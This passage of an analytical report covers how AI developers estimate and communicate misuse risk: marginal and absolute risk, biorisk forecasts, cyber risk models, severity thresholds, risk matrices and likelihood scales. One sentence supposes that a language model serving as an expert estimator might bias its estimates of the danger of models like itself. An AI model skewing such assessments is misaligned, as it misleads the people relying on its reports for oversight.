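The Poisson calculation also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but criminals tend to reuse a technique that works. If the extra successes came in batches of three, the expected number would still be 0.6 a year, but the chance of at least one in a given year would fall from 45% to 18%, and any year with extra successes would have at least three.

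### Marginal and absolute risk

The 45% is a marginal risk. The absolute risk in the original example, the chance of at least one successful attack of any kind in the year, is 98% without the model and 99% with it. A company could therefore report the same estimates as either a 45% chance that its model causes an additional hospital attack or a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of an attack.

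The change is easier to see in the chance of eight or more attacks in a year, which rises from about 5% to 9.5%. That threshold would matter if neighbouring hospitals could absorb the patients from seven attacks a year but not from eight. A report could avoid most of the confusion by giving the expected number of attacks a year, which is 4 without the model, plus 0.6 because of it, for a total of 4.6.

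The marginal figure also depends on what criminals could use instead of the new model. Suppose they could use a rival company's model that raises their success rate to 2.8%. Compared with that model, the new one adds only 0.12 successes a year, and the chance of at least one extra success falls to 11%. This comparison is fair for judging what would happen if the company cancelled its release, but it is a poor guide to whether hospitals are safe. Five companies could release models in turn, each raising the success rate by 0.2 percentage points. Each could truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.12 successful attacks a year, even though together they would have added the full 0.6.

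Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for the research organisation SaferAI. They found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry over time.

### Expert forecasts of an epidemic

Too few biological attacks have occurred to supply even a rough baseline, so researchers have asked experts to forecast. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the probability, for the year 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

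The median expert put the probability at 0.3%. Participants then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios, each of which assumed that AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% for the scenario in which AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar answers.

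Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. Together with SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. The forecasts don't quite support the conclusion that the risk had therefore risen to 1.5%. An expert who expected no model to pass the test until the 2030s might decide, on seeing one pass in 2025, that the test was easier than she had assumed. Her 1.5% may also include the effects of other advances, because if AI passes the test by early 2026, it has probably improved quickly in many other ways too.

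Experts in the study also estimated how safeguards would affect the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their models' files private and prevented jailbreaks, and major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. An AI company could not take credit for all of that reduction in its own risk report, because part of it depends on laws regulating DNA sellers.

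### Testing the forecasters

The laboratory trial with 153 novices let the institute compare forecasts with a known result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. Thirty of the 77 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

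| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three types of forecaster expected AI to help, but it did not measurably help. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because it is hard to remember how difficult a familiar technique is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

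The same forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues suggest that the added information built consensus, but the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of them may have moved towards the group.

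Forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the group without AI. That result would raise their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to only 0.7%. Laboratory skill is one of several obstacles, and the definition of an outbreak includes accidental laboratory leaks, which may not become much more or less likely if novices are better trained.

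This second group's initial median forecast was 0.3%. By then o3 had matched the virologists, and the earlier experts had predicted 1.5% if a model did so. The two panels differed, they forecast slightly different events, and some of the second panel may not have known about o3's result. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about using a conditional forecast once its condition has come true.

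### Building an estimate from its parts

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) builds the probability from separate estimates that other people can dispute one at a time, whereas an expert who answers "0.3%" doesn't have to explain how she arrived at it. Righetti, who also co-wrote the 2025 survey study, considers a single route to harm, in which one to five people without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

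His model has six parts:

- the number of people at each level of scientific training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the effect of obstacles outside the laboratory, such as screening and the police
- the share of capable people who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The first five give the annual probability, assuming tests show that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus and helps write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory, and assuming nobody introduces new safeguards.

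Under this condition, Righetti estimates that the number of people who could carry out such an attack would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the probability only about sevenfold, largely because he assumes that a capable person with a doctorate in laboratory biology is at least five times as likely to try as one without, and most of the newly capable people don't have one.

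An AI evaluation can measure only the second part and, to some extent, the third. Righetti had to use case studies, comparisons with other kinds of violence, surveys and interviews to estimate how many people would try to start an epidemic. A developer could run a perfect laboratory trial and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of ten if it misjudged that number.

Righetti's 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and from 0.15% to 13% with AI. Much of the uncertainty is common to both estimates, so the overlap between the intervals doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If there are fewer would-be attackers than he assumes, for example, both estimates fall. The proportional increase can therefore be more certain than either estimate, which gives developers a good reason to report marginal risk alongside absolute risk.

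Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own values. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's. This is only mild support for his estimates, because the reviewers worked from his report and used his model's structure, and might have produced quite different estimates without them.

The three biological estimates look similar enough to invite comparison, but they concern different events and conditions.

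| Estimate | Event | Condition | Baseline | With the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 survey | Human-caused epidemic in 2028, more than 100,000 deaths | AI matches a top team of virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak in 2028, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 25% of novices with AI succeed in a repeated trial, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |
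| Righetti | Deliberate epidemic started by one to five people, more than 10,000 deaths, in any one year | AI adds 10 percentage points to graduates' success and helps with attack plans | 0.15% | 1.0% |

All three estimates concern what AI in general could make possible, not the marginal risk of a particular model. If a company's model met one of the conditions after several rivals' models had, it would add much less risk.

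### From cyber benchmarks to attack rates

Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, describe the organization's attempt to connect benchmark scores to the risk of cyberattack. Analysts first choose scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a target and a way in, such as a criminal group that sends phishing emails to hospital staff. They use historical data to estimate how often such attacks happen and succeed without AI, then divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

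Next, experts judge whether, and by how much, a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two common tests of hacking ability, would increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of completing each step, and the harm from each success. Finally, a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the range of expert answers, producing a range for the expected damage in a year.

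SaferAI found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack it modelled, but for different reasons. In some scenarios AI gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part. The reason affects how a hospital's security team can best respond. The team needs to handle more alarms if AI mainly increases the number of attempts. If AI mainly helps with one step, such as moving from a receptionist's computer to the patient records, the team can concentrate on blocking that step.

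Small errors grow quickly in a model with many steps. Suppose an attack has five steps and an overall success rate of 2%. If AI raises the chance of completing each step by a relative 8%, the overall rate rises to about 3%. If the experts overestimate the chance of completing each step by a relative 20%, their overall estimate is about two and a half times too high. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but experts who misread a benchmark are likely to misread it in the same direction for every step.

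Jackson and colleagues discuss the related problem that abilities tend to improve together. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, yet most current risk models treat these steps as independent. Analysts could estimate how each pair of quantities is related, but five quantities have ten pairs and ten have forty-five, and each pair would need its own evidence, which usually doesn't exist.

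Good experts are also scarce, because few people know both hacking and AI well. SaferAI therefore experimented with language models acting as experts. Early research suggests that the models' estimates can be coherent and can agree with human ones, but nobody has shown that they are accurate for AI risks. The models are also estimating the danger of models like themselves, and one that could infer the purpose of the exercise might be biased toward understating or overstating that danger.

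Jackson and some of her co-authors have proposed using a Bayesian network instead, which is a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. The network can include what defenders do, so that a hospital's backups reduce the probability of serious harm even if an intruder gets in. However, a yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no inputs needs 1,024 probabilities, and the standard version cannot represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

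### Bands instead of single figures

Nuclear engineers faced a similar lack of accident data in the 1970s. They divided a reactor accident into a sequence of smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates. This method, called *probabilistic risk assessment*, works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail and know how often parts such as pumps and valves break down. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a modern AI model has no comparable parts and might fail in ways that nobody listed.

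Their version replaces precise probabilities with broad bands, for instance one for each tenfold increase in likelihood. Assessors work through a standard list of a model's abilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, trace how each could lead to harm, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. The estimates measure absolute risk, so a company can't get a better result just because its competitors are dangerous too.

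Likelihood bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 1.05%, but they can hide important changes. If one band ran from 0.1% to 1% a year, a sixfold increase from 0.15% to 0.9% would not show on the report card, while a much smaller increase, from 0.9% to 1.1%, would move a threat into a higher band. Assessors could reduce this problem by stating where in the band an estimate lies and which way it has moved since the last report.

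### Probabilities or capability thresholds

Researchers disagree about whether developers should publish likelihood estimates for each threat. Developers could instead rely on capability thresholds, which they can apply without stating how likely an attack is.

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should state the most risk it will accept as a probability and severity of harm, then choose capability thresholds and safeguards that keep the risk below that level. A company that states no such limit still decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders cannot see that decision or notice if the company starts accepting more risk. The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and none scored above 25% for stating its risk tolerance. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

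These scores call for some caution because SaferAI develops quantitative risk models itself, and it judged young policies against practices that aviation and nuclear power have refined over decades. The review also graded companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. But its complaint about vague words is valid even if one distrusts probabilities, because a company could define "severe" with a measurable condition that involves no probability.

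Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) places 18 models from several companies in green, yellow or red zones for each type of threat. A developer can release a green model routinely, must strengthen safeguards for a yellow one, and must suspend work on a red one. No model was in the red zone for any threat. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone. Developers can act directly on these results, and other laboratories can repeat the tests behind them, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how many attacks to expect.

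The main objection to probabilities is that nobody can tell whether they are right. Participants in the 2026 workshop worried that a detailed model built on sparse data gives a "false sense of accuracy", and that small, reasonable changes to its inputs can greatly change its conclusions. Any model covers only some of the routes to harm, so its total may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Earlier estimates of terrorism risk had similar problems. Righetti recounts a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, a forecast that a single outcome could neither confirm nor refute. He also notes that two researchers using similar models of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions.

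Even when attacks are frequent, a change in their rate can take decades to detect. In the ransomware example, the number of successful attacks would vary by about two in either direction from year to year through chance alone. If the true average rose from 4 to 4.6, analysts would need about 90 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, and criminals and hospitals would change their methods many times in that period.

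Some sceptics doubt the underlying research as well as the numbers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) described studies of AI and biological risk as early-stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods. The trial with 153 novices has since supplied some of the missing evidence, and its result gave the sceptics some support.

These are good reasons not to base a release decision on a figure such as 1.0%, but weaker reasons to leave likelihood out of a report, because a capability threshold also depends on a judgement about likelihood. If a company adds safeguards when its model helps 10% more graduates to make a virus, it has decided that the risk at 9% is tolerable. It must have had some view of how many of those graduates would try, and readers can't question that view unless the company writes it down. The EU Code at least makes companies state their probability estimates,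 although Jackson and colleagues note that it requires "state of the art" methods without defining them.

How accurate an estimate has to be also depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues suggest cautious, high estimates for setting thresholds and accept rougher ones for choosing between safeguards. Two models can give different estimates of the total damage and still show the same safeguard reducing it most.

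In the ransomware example, suppose a government can pay either for filters that make the model useless in 40 of the 60 attempts or for hospital security that halves the success rate of every attempt. If the model gives no help, the filters prevent no attacks and the hospital security prevents 2 a year. If the model raises the success rate to 3%, the filters prevent 0.4 and the hospital security prevents 2.3. At 6%, the filters prevent 1.6 and the hospital security prevents 3.2. The evaluators could only place the chance of an extra attack between 0 and 91%, but hospital security prevents more attacks than the filters across that whole range.

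## Stating severity and combining it with likelihood

In the ransomware example, a new model leads to 0.6 extra successful attacks on hospitals a year, which gives a 45% chance of at least one. To plan, a health ministry also needs to know how severe an attack would be, because it might mean a week of cancelled appointments at one hospital or the loss of emergency care across a region. The answer depends on whether the ministry asks about the usual attack, the worst one it should prepare for, or the average.

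### Typical, worst plausible and expected harm

Suppose 98% of successful attacks cost $5 million each in repairs, lost income and disrupted treatment. The other 2% spread through software that many hospitals share and cost $1 billion each. The typical harm is $5 million and the worst plausible harm is $1 billion. The *expected harm*, the average weighted by probability, is 0.98 × $5 million + 0.02 × $1 billion, or about $25 million per successful attack.

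The average cost in the example is $25 million, but no attack costs that amount, and four fifths of the average comes from the rare $1 billion case. An insurer that covers thousands of hospitals around the world could set its prices by the average. A single hospital would do better to budget for $5 million, while a ministry that wants to know whether hospitals could take in one another's patients needs to consider the $1 billion case.

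The model adds 0.6 successful attacks a year, which raises the expected annual loss by about $15 million. The chance of an extra billion-dollar loss is about 1.2% a year (0.6 × 0.02). Counting all attacks, including those that don't use the model, the chance of at least one billion-dollar loss in a year rises from 7.7% to 8.8%.

A report can mislead by pairing the likelihood of one case with the severity of another. If a developer wrote "a 45% chance of an attack costing up to $1 billion", both figures would be correct, but a reader who multiplied them would get $450 million a year, thirty times the true expected loss. Each severity needs its own likelihood, here about 44% for at least one extra $5 million attack and 1.2% for an extra $1 billion attack.

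The rare case is also the hardest to estimate. If only 1% of successes cost a billion dollars, the expected harm per success falls to about $15 million, and if 4% do, it rises to about $45 million. At four successes a year, a country would need more than twelve years to record 50, and there would still be a 36% chance that none of them was a billion-dollar attack. In that case, analysts who averaged the losses would get $5 million, a fifth of the true figure.

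A model can also make attacks worse without making them more frequent. Criminals who use the model in this example succeed 1.8 times a year, and 1.2 of those successes would have happened anyway. Suppose the model also helps them reach the shared software, so that 4% of their successes cost a billion dollars instead of 2%. The expected number of extra billion-dollar losses then rises from 0.012 to 0.048 a year (1.8 × 0.04 − 1.2 × 0.02), although the criminals still succeed 1.8 times a year. Anthropic raised a similar problem for biological weapons in February, saying that how much of the damage one could attribute to AI would depend on how far it had helped the attackers and what they would have done without it.

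### The reasonable worst case

Emergency planners often need one scenario per threat that is bad enough to test their preparations but not so extreme that nobody could prepare for it. The UK government's National Risk Register, which describes the most serious risks facing the country, uses a *reasonable worst-case scenario* for this, meaning the worst plausible version of an event after assessors have discounted highly unlikely variations. It isn't a forecast of what will probably happen, and its likelihood is the chance of that specific scenario, not of any event of the same type.

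Assessors still have to decide which variations are too unlikely to include. In the ransomware example, a government that looked at all attacks would see an 8.8% annual chance of a billion-dollar loss and would probably plan for it. A developer that looked only at the 1.2% its own model adds might leave that event out, and its report would then give $5 million as the worst case. The developer could avoid this by using the absolute risk to choose the scenario and then stating how much its model adds to that risk.

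A single scenario also doesn't show how harm varies below the worst case. A second type of attack that cost $1 billion every time would have the same worst case as the hospital attacks but forty times the expected harm per success. Adding one line to the report with the typical harm beside the worst case lets readers see the difference.

### Where the law and the companies draw the line

Reports often state severity relative to a threshold, such as "catastrophic", so it matters where that threshold is set. California's SB 53 (as archived by AGORA, a collection of AI laws) sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

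In its February report, Anthropic used "catastrophic risk" in what it called the plain meaning of the term, for the worst harms advanced AI might cause, such as threats to humanity's existence and the breakdown of global systems. It did not attach a figure to the term.

| Term | People | Money | A $1 billion attack on hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | At the line, if the other conditions apply |
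| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Far below the line |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | No figure | No figure | Far below the examples given |

A company could therefore report no catastrophic risk in one document and a catastrophic risk in another without contradicting itself. It could also write that a model poses little risk of severe harm while expecting the model to contribute to attacks that cost several billion dollars each. Readers can notice this only if the report prints the definition next to the rating.

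California's law also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so 300 hospital attacks at $5 million each wouldn't count, although together they cost $1.5 billion. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The ransomware example would fall outside this part of the definition even if the loss were much larger, because criminals direct the attack. The law also excludes risks from information that a model provides if someone could find it in a substantially similar form elsewhere. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no probability.

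The threshold for reporting incidents is much lower. If a developer loses control of a model and this causes any death or bodily injury, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. The lower threshold makes sense because a small accident can be a useful warning of a large one.

The single-incident condition resembles a distinction Anthropic draws between chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thinks chemical attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to detect them before then. A pathogen can spread from one release, so the company prioritizes biological threats with pandemic potential. It argues that the expected harm from these threats is substantial even if few people attempt an attack, because of how severe the consequences could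 be.

People disagree about the severity of even a disaster that has already happened. As a comparison for biological weapons, Anthropic cites estimates of the cost of COVID-19. In 2020, the United Nations forecast nearly $8.5 trillion in lost economic output over two years, and the International Monetary Fund forecast $28 trillion over six. A later estimate for the United States alone was $16 trillion (range $10 trillion to $22 trillion), but it counted damage to health as well as to the economy. Someone who writes "as bad as COVID-19" should at least say which losses they are counting and over what period.

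A scale with several levels is more informative than a single threshold, since an event that causes just over $1 billion in damage needs a different response from one that causes a hundred times as much. The risk assessment method by Wisakanto and colleagues has six severity levels, from marginal but non-trivial harm to global catastrophe, and defines each separately for deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other kinds of harm. An attack that kills few people but ruins an economy can then receive a high severity level without anyone having to assign a monetary value to deaths.

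### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

Organisations often combine likelihood and severity in a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood bands along one side, severity bands along the other, and a rating in each cell. The matrix is appealing because assessors can place a threat in a cell without knowing its exact probability or severity.

A simple matrix might divide likelihood at 10% a year and severity at $100 million. A threat above both thresholds is "high", a threat above only one is "medium", and a threat below both is "low". The table applies this matrix to two invented threats and to the extra ransomware attacks.

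| Threat | Chance in a year | Loss per event | Matrix rating | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $900 million | Medium | $81 million |
| B | 11% | $110 million | High | $12 million |
| Extra ordinary hospital attacks | 44% | $5 million | Medium | $3 million |
| Extra billion-dollar hospital attack | 1.2% | $1 billion | Medium | $12 million |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is nearly seven times larger. B is just over both cutoffs, while A is far over one but just under the other. Both types of hospital attack get the same rating, although the billion-dollar type accounts for four times as much expected loss.

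In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. When more severe hazards are less frequent, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Severe attacks tend to be rarer than mild ones, so this problem can affect AI reports.

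Expected loss isn't the only thing that matters, because a society can reasonably worry more about one disaster than about many small losses with the same total. But that doesn't justify the matrix's result here, since A is more severe and also has the larger expected loss. Someone who especially wants to avoid disasters has even more reason to put A first.

Using more bands reduces some of these errors but doesn't remove them. If every band covers a tenfold range of likelihood or severity, two threats in the same cell can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. Assessors can also change a rating by dividing a threat differently. Suppose a country has two regions, each with an independent 9% chance of a $900 million attack. Each region's threat is "medium" in the simple matrix, but the chance of at least one such attack is 17%, which makes the national threat "high".

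The workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues uses broad bands. It counts how many scenarios fall into each combination of likelihood and severity and records the reasoning for each scenario, so readers can still see why it was placed there. Under its instructions, team members who disagree examine one another's reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against underestimating a threat, but it could make well-studied threats look mild beside those that experts still argue about. The published workbook was an early version, and user testing had only begun.

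A developer that has numbers should publish them and use the matrix, if at all, as a summary. Many developers don't have numbers they trust, and without a matrix they would often give an unexplained judgement instead.

### The European avalanche matrix

European avalanche forecasters use a matrix mainly to make their judgements consistent. *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool* (Müller, Techel and Mitterer, 2025) describes how the European Avalanche Warning Services, an association of national and regional forecasters, revised it. The danger scale these services have shared since 1993 describes five levels in words, but it doesn't cover every situation. For example, a forecaster who found poorly bonded snow on only some slopes couldn't tell from the descriptions whether the level should be "moderate" or "considerable".

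The revised matrix has three inputs. *Snowpack stability* is how easily an avalanche starts at a given point, from very poor to good. *Frequency* is how common the points with the weakest stability are, and its main classes are "many", "some" and "a few". *Avalanche size* runs from 1 to 5. The danger is always low when stability is good. The other 45 combinations each have a suggested danger level.

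To fill in the matrix, the working group asked forecasters to assign a level to each combination without discussing it with one another. It collected 76 responses from twelve countries, including two drawn from quantitative studies, and took the median for each cell. Respondents were almost unanimous at the extremes of the matrix but agreed much less in between. In 27 of the 45 cells, the responses varied enough for the group to add a second level in brackets. For very poor stability at some points and avalanches up to size 3, the suggested level is 3, with 4 in brackets, because about a third of the responses gave a different level.

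Forecasters then tested the matrix in their daily work over three winters. In four cells they almost always chose the same level, so the group removed the alternative. Six other cells came up too rarely to check, so the group removed their colour to show that they were uncertain.

Forecasters using the matrix have to state their inputs, so two people who disagree about the danger level can see whether they disagree about stability, frequency or size. A forecaster who is unsure can mark several cells. Müller and colleagues report that disagreement about the inputs is now the main obstacle to more consistent ratings. Frequency is particularly hard to rate because "some" covers a wide range and has no clear boundary with "many" or "a few".

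This defends matrices well against the charge that they are useless, but only partly answers Cox. The avalanche services don't claim that their levels rank days by expected loss, and experts chose the level for each cell instead of deriving it from two cut-offs. Still, forecasters can consistently apply a matrix that is wrong. The winter tests examined how reliably forecasters judged the inputs and how they used the matrix, but could not compare the ratings with the true danger because nobody can measure avalanche danger directly. Forecasters who tend to adopt the level the matrix gives can also make a doubtful cell look well supported.

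AI developers would find it harder to build something similar. An avalanche forecaster can picture a size 3 avalanche, but experts on AI misuse have few real cases to compare, so they might agree on a cell only because they have read the same reports. Developers could still copy some of the working group's habits, such as collecting judgements independently, printing two ratings where experts disagree, and marking the cells that have never been checked against experience.

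### One rating or a profile

A matrix rates one threat, but a report may cover four or five. Under the avalanche services' rule, if two avalanche problems affect different areas and the bulletin can't rate them separately, forecasters publish the higher of the two levels. If the problems overlap, the combined danger may deserve a higher level than either would alone.

Taking the highest rating is cautious and simple, and it prevents mild threats from lowering the overall rating when there is a serious one. It would work less well for an AI model, because a model with one "moderate" threat would get the same overall rating as a model with five, and a developer that reduced four of the five would see no improvement in that rating. Threats can also share a cause, such as theft of the model, so two moderate ratings might together justify a higher overall rating.

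The alternative is a profile, which gives several results side by side. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from September, tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology and reported a profile for each. The researchers measured each model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and tested how well it resisted five rounds of increasing pressure to help with something harmful. They also gave it open-ended hazardous requests, recorded the share that produced no usable answer, and scored how complete and practical the remaining answers were.

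They argue that adding these results together would be meaningless because each uses a different unit. But they multiply the last two to get a composite, the average severity score per request. Some results show how much this composite leaves out.

| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Requests with no usable answer | Severity score of answers given | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
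| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.3% | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 12.0% | 72.8 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 18.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same composite for opposite reasons. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered everything, but with less severe content than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which withheld some answers. A developer trying to improve these models should teach both to refuse more often, and would also need to reduce what DeepSeek-V4-Pro reveals when it does answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the third-highest composite of the twelve models despite the lowest knowledge scores, so a regulator who looked only at the composite would worry more about this old model than about GPT-5.5.

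The composite also depends on what counts as a refusal. Claude Opus 4.8 did not answer 18% of requests, including 17% that got empty replies, which probably came from a filter outside the model. If only visible refusals count, its composite rises from 63.9 to 77.2. The lower figure is more relevant to ordinary customers, and the higher one to someone who can bypass the filter.

Jin and colleagues warn that the composite is in points on their scoring scale and is not a calibrated probability of real-world harm. Their "severity" describes a piece of text, not the number of people an attack would hurt, and the calculation leaves out how many attackers exist and whether they could carry out the instructions. The scores also run high. On a sample of 50 answers, the AI judge that produced them scored 18.4 points above the average of three human experts on the 100-point scale. The researchers therefore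 use the composite to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

Wisakanto and colleagues also reject a single score for a whole system, because it hides how different risks would affect society. They group scenarios under broader headings, such as critical infrastructure failures, and let readers choose headings that suit their purpose. A hospital regulator, for example, could look at everything that might interrupt patient care, whether it began with a criminal or a malfunctioning model.

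Profiles leave readers to decide how much each entry matters. A company's board must still make a single decision about releasing a model with a good cybersecurity result and a bad biology result, unless it can offer the two abilities to different customers. In February, Anthropic published four separate ratings and then stated that its continued development and release of models had a net benefit for society. Because that conclusion also depends on the benefits of the company's work, a reader can accept all four ratings and still reject it.

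## Putting likelihood and confidence into words

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, which anyone can check by tossing one a thousand times. A health official asked whether a newly discovered pathogen will cause an outbreak in the first city it reaches might also answer 50%, because she has no idea. The two likelihoods are equal, but only the coin's is based on good evidence.

The difference hardly matters for a single bet, but it does matter once new evidence comes in. If the coin lands heads three times in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50%. But if the pathogen causes outbreaks in the first three cities, the official should raise her estimate for the fourth to 80%, assuming she began by treating every possible outbreak rate as equally plausible.

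It also matters when one estimate covers many events. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 0.1%. Under the official's assumption, the chance of outbreaks in all of the first ten cities is 1 in 11, or about 9%, because if the rate is high, it is high in every city. A planner who treated her 50% like the coin's would be badly unprepared for outbreaks in all ten.

### The climate panel's method

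The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has separate vocabularies for confidence and likelihood. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set them out in a 2010 guidance note for the panel's authors.

Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high, and use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this choice, but more evidence and more agreement should lead to more confidence.

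Confidence in this sense is not a probability. For its previous assessment, the panel had defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made it easy to confuse with a likelihood. The 2010 guidance dropped the numbers.

Authors assess likelihood last. They use the likelihood scale when their confidence is high or very high, and they need not then state their confidence. If they know less, they give a range, an order of magnitude or only the direction of a change, depending on what the evidence supports. Under the guidance, authors present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern and explain why they are including them.

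An AI developer that followed this rule strictly would publish very few likelihoods, since hardly any estimate of AI misuse rests on robust evidence and high agreement. The exception for major concerns would cover catastrophic risks, but only if the developer also gave its reasons.

### The US intelligence standard

In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

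Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203, 2015) now gives American analysts a fixed scale. The table compares it with the climate panel's.

| Term | Climate panel | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (ICD 203: almost certain) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (ICD 203: roughly even chance) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
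| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (ICD 203: almost no chance) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The panel's bands overlap, so "likely" means at least 66% and includes the "very likely" range. The intelligence bands do not overlap. An 85% chance is therefore "likely" on the panel's scale and "very likely" on the intelligence scale, so a developer that borrows either set of terms has to name the scale it is using.

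Neither scale helps much with rare catastrophes. Righetti's two estimates of the chance of a deliberate epidemic, 0.15% and about 1.0% a year, are both "exceptionally unlikely" on the panel's scale, even though one is about seven times the other. The lower estimate is below the bottom of the American scale.

Under ICD 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only the "high". In January 2025 a CIA spokesperson said that the agency had low confidence that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. "Low" described the reporting behind the judgement, so anyone who took it for the probability would have wrongly concluded that the agency thought a natural origin more likely.

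A confidence level without reasons meets only part of the directive's standard. The directive also tells analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in their knowledge, and, where appropriate, to name developments that would change it.

### How readers interpret the words

Fixed scales help only if readers know them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave volunteers sentences from the panel's report, such as a statement that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent, and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. People's answers differed widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. Even participants who could consult the panel's conversion table while answering misread the terms. Answers came closer to the official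 meanings when the numbers appeared beside the words in the sentence.

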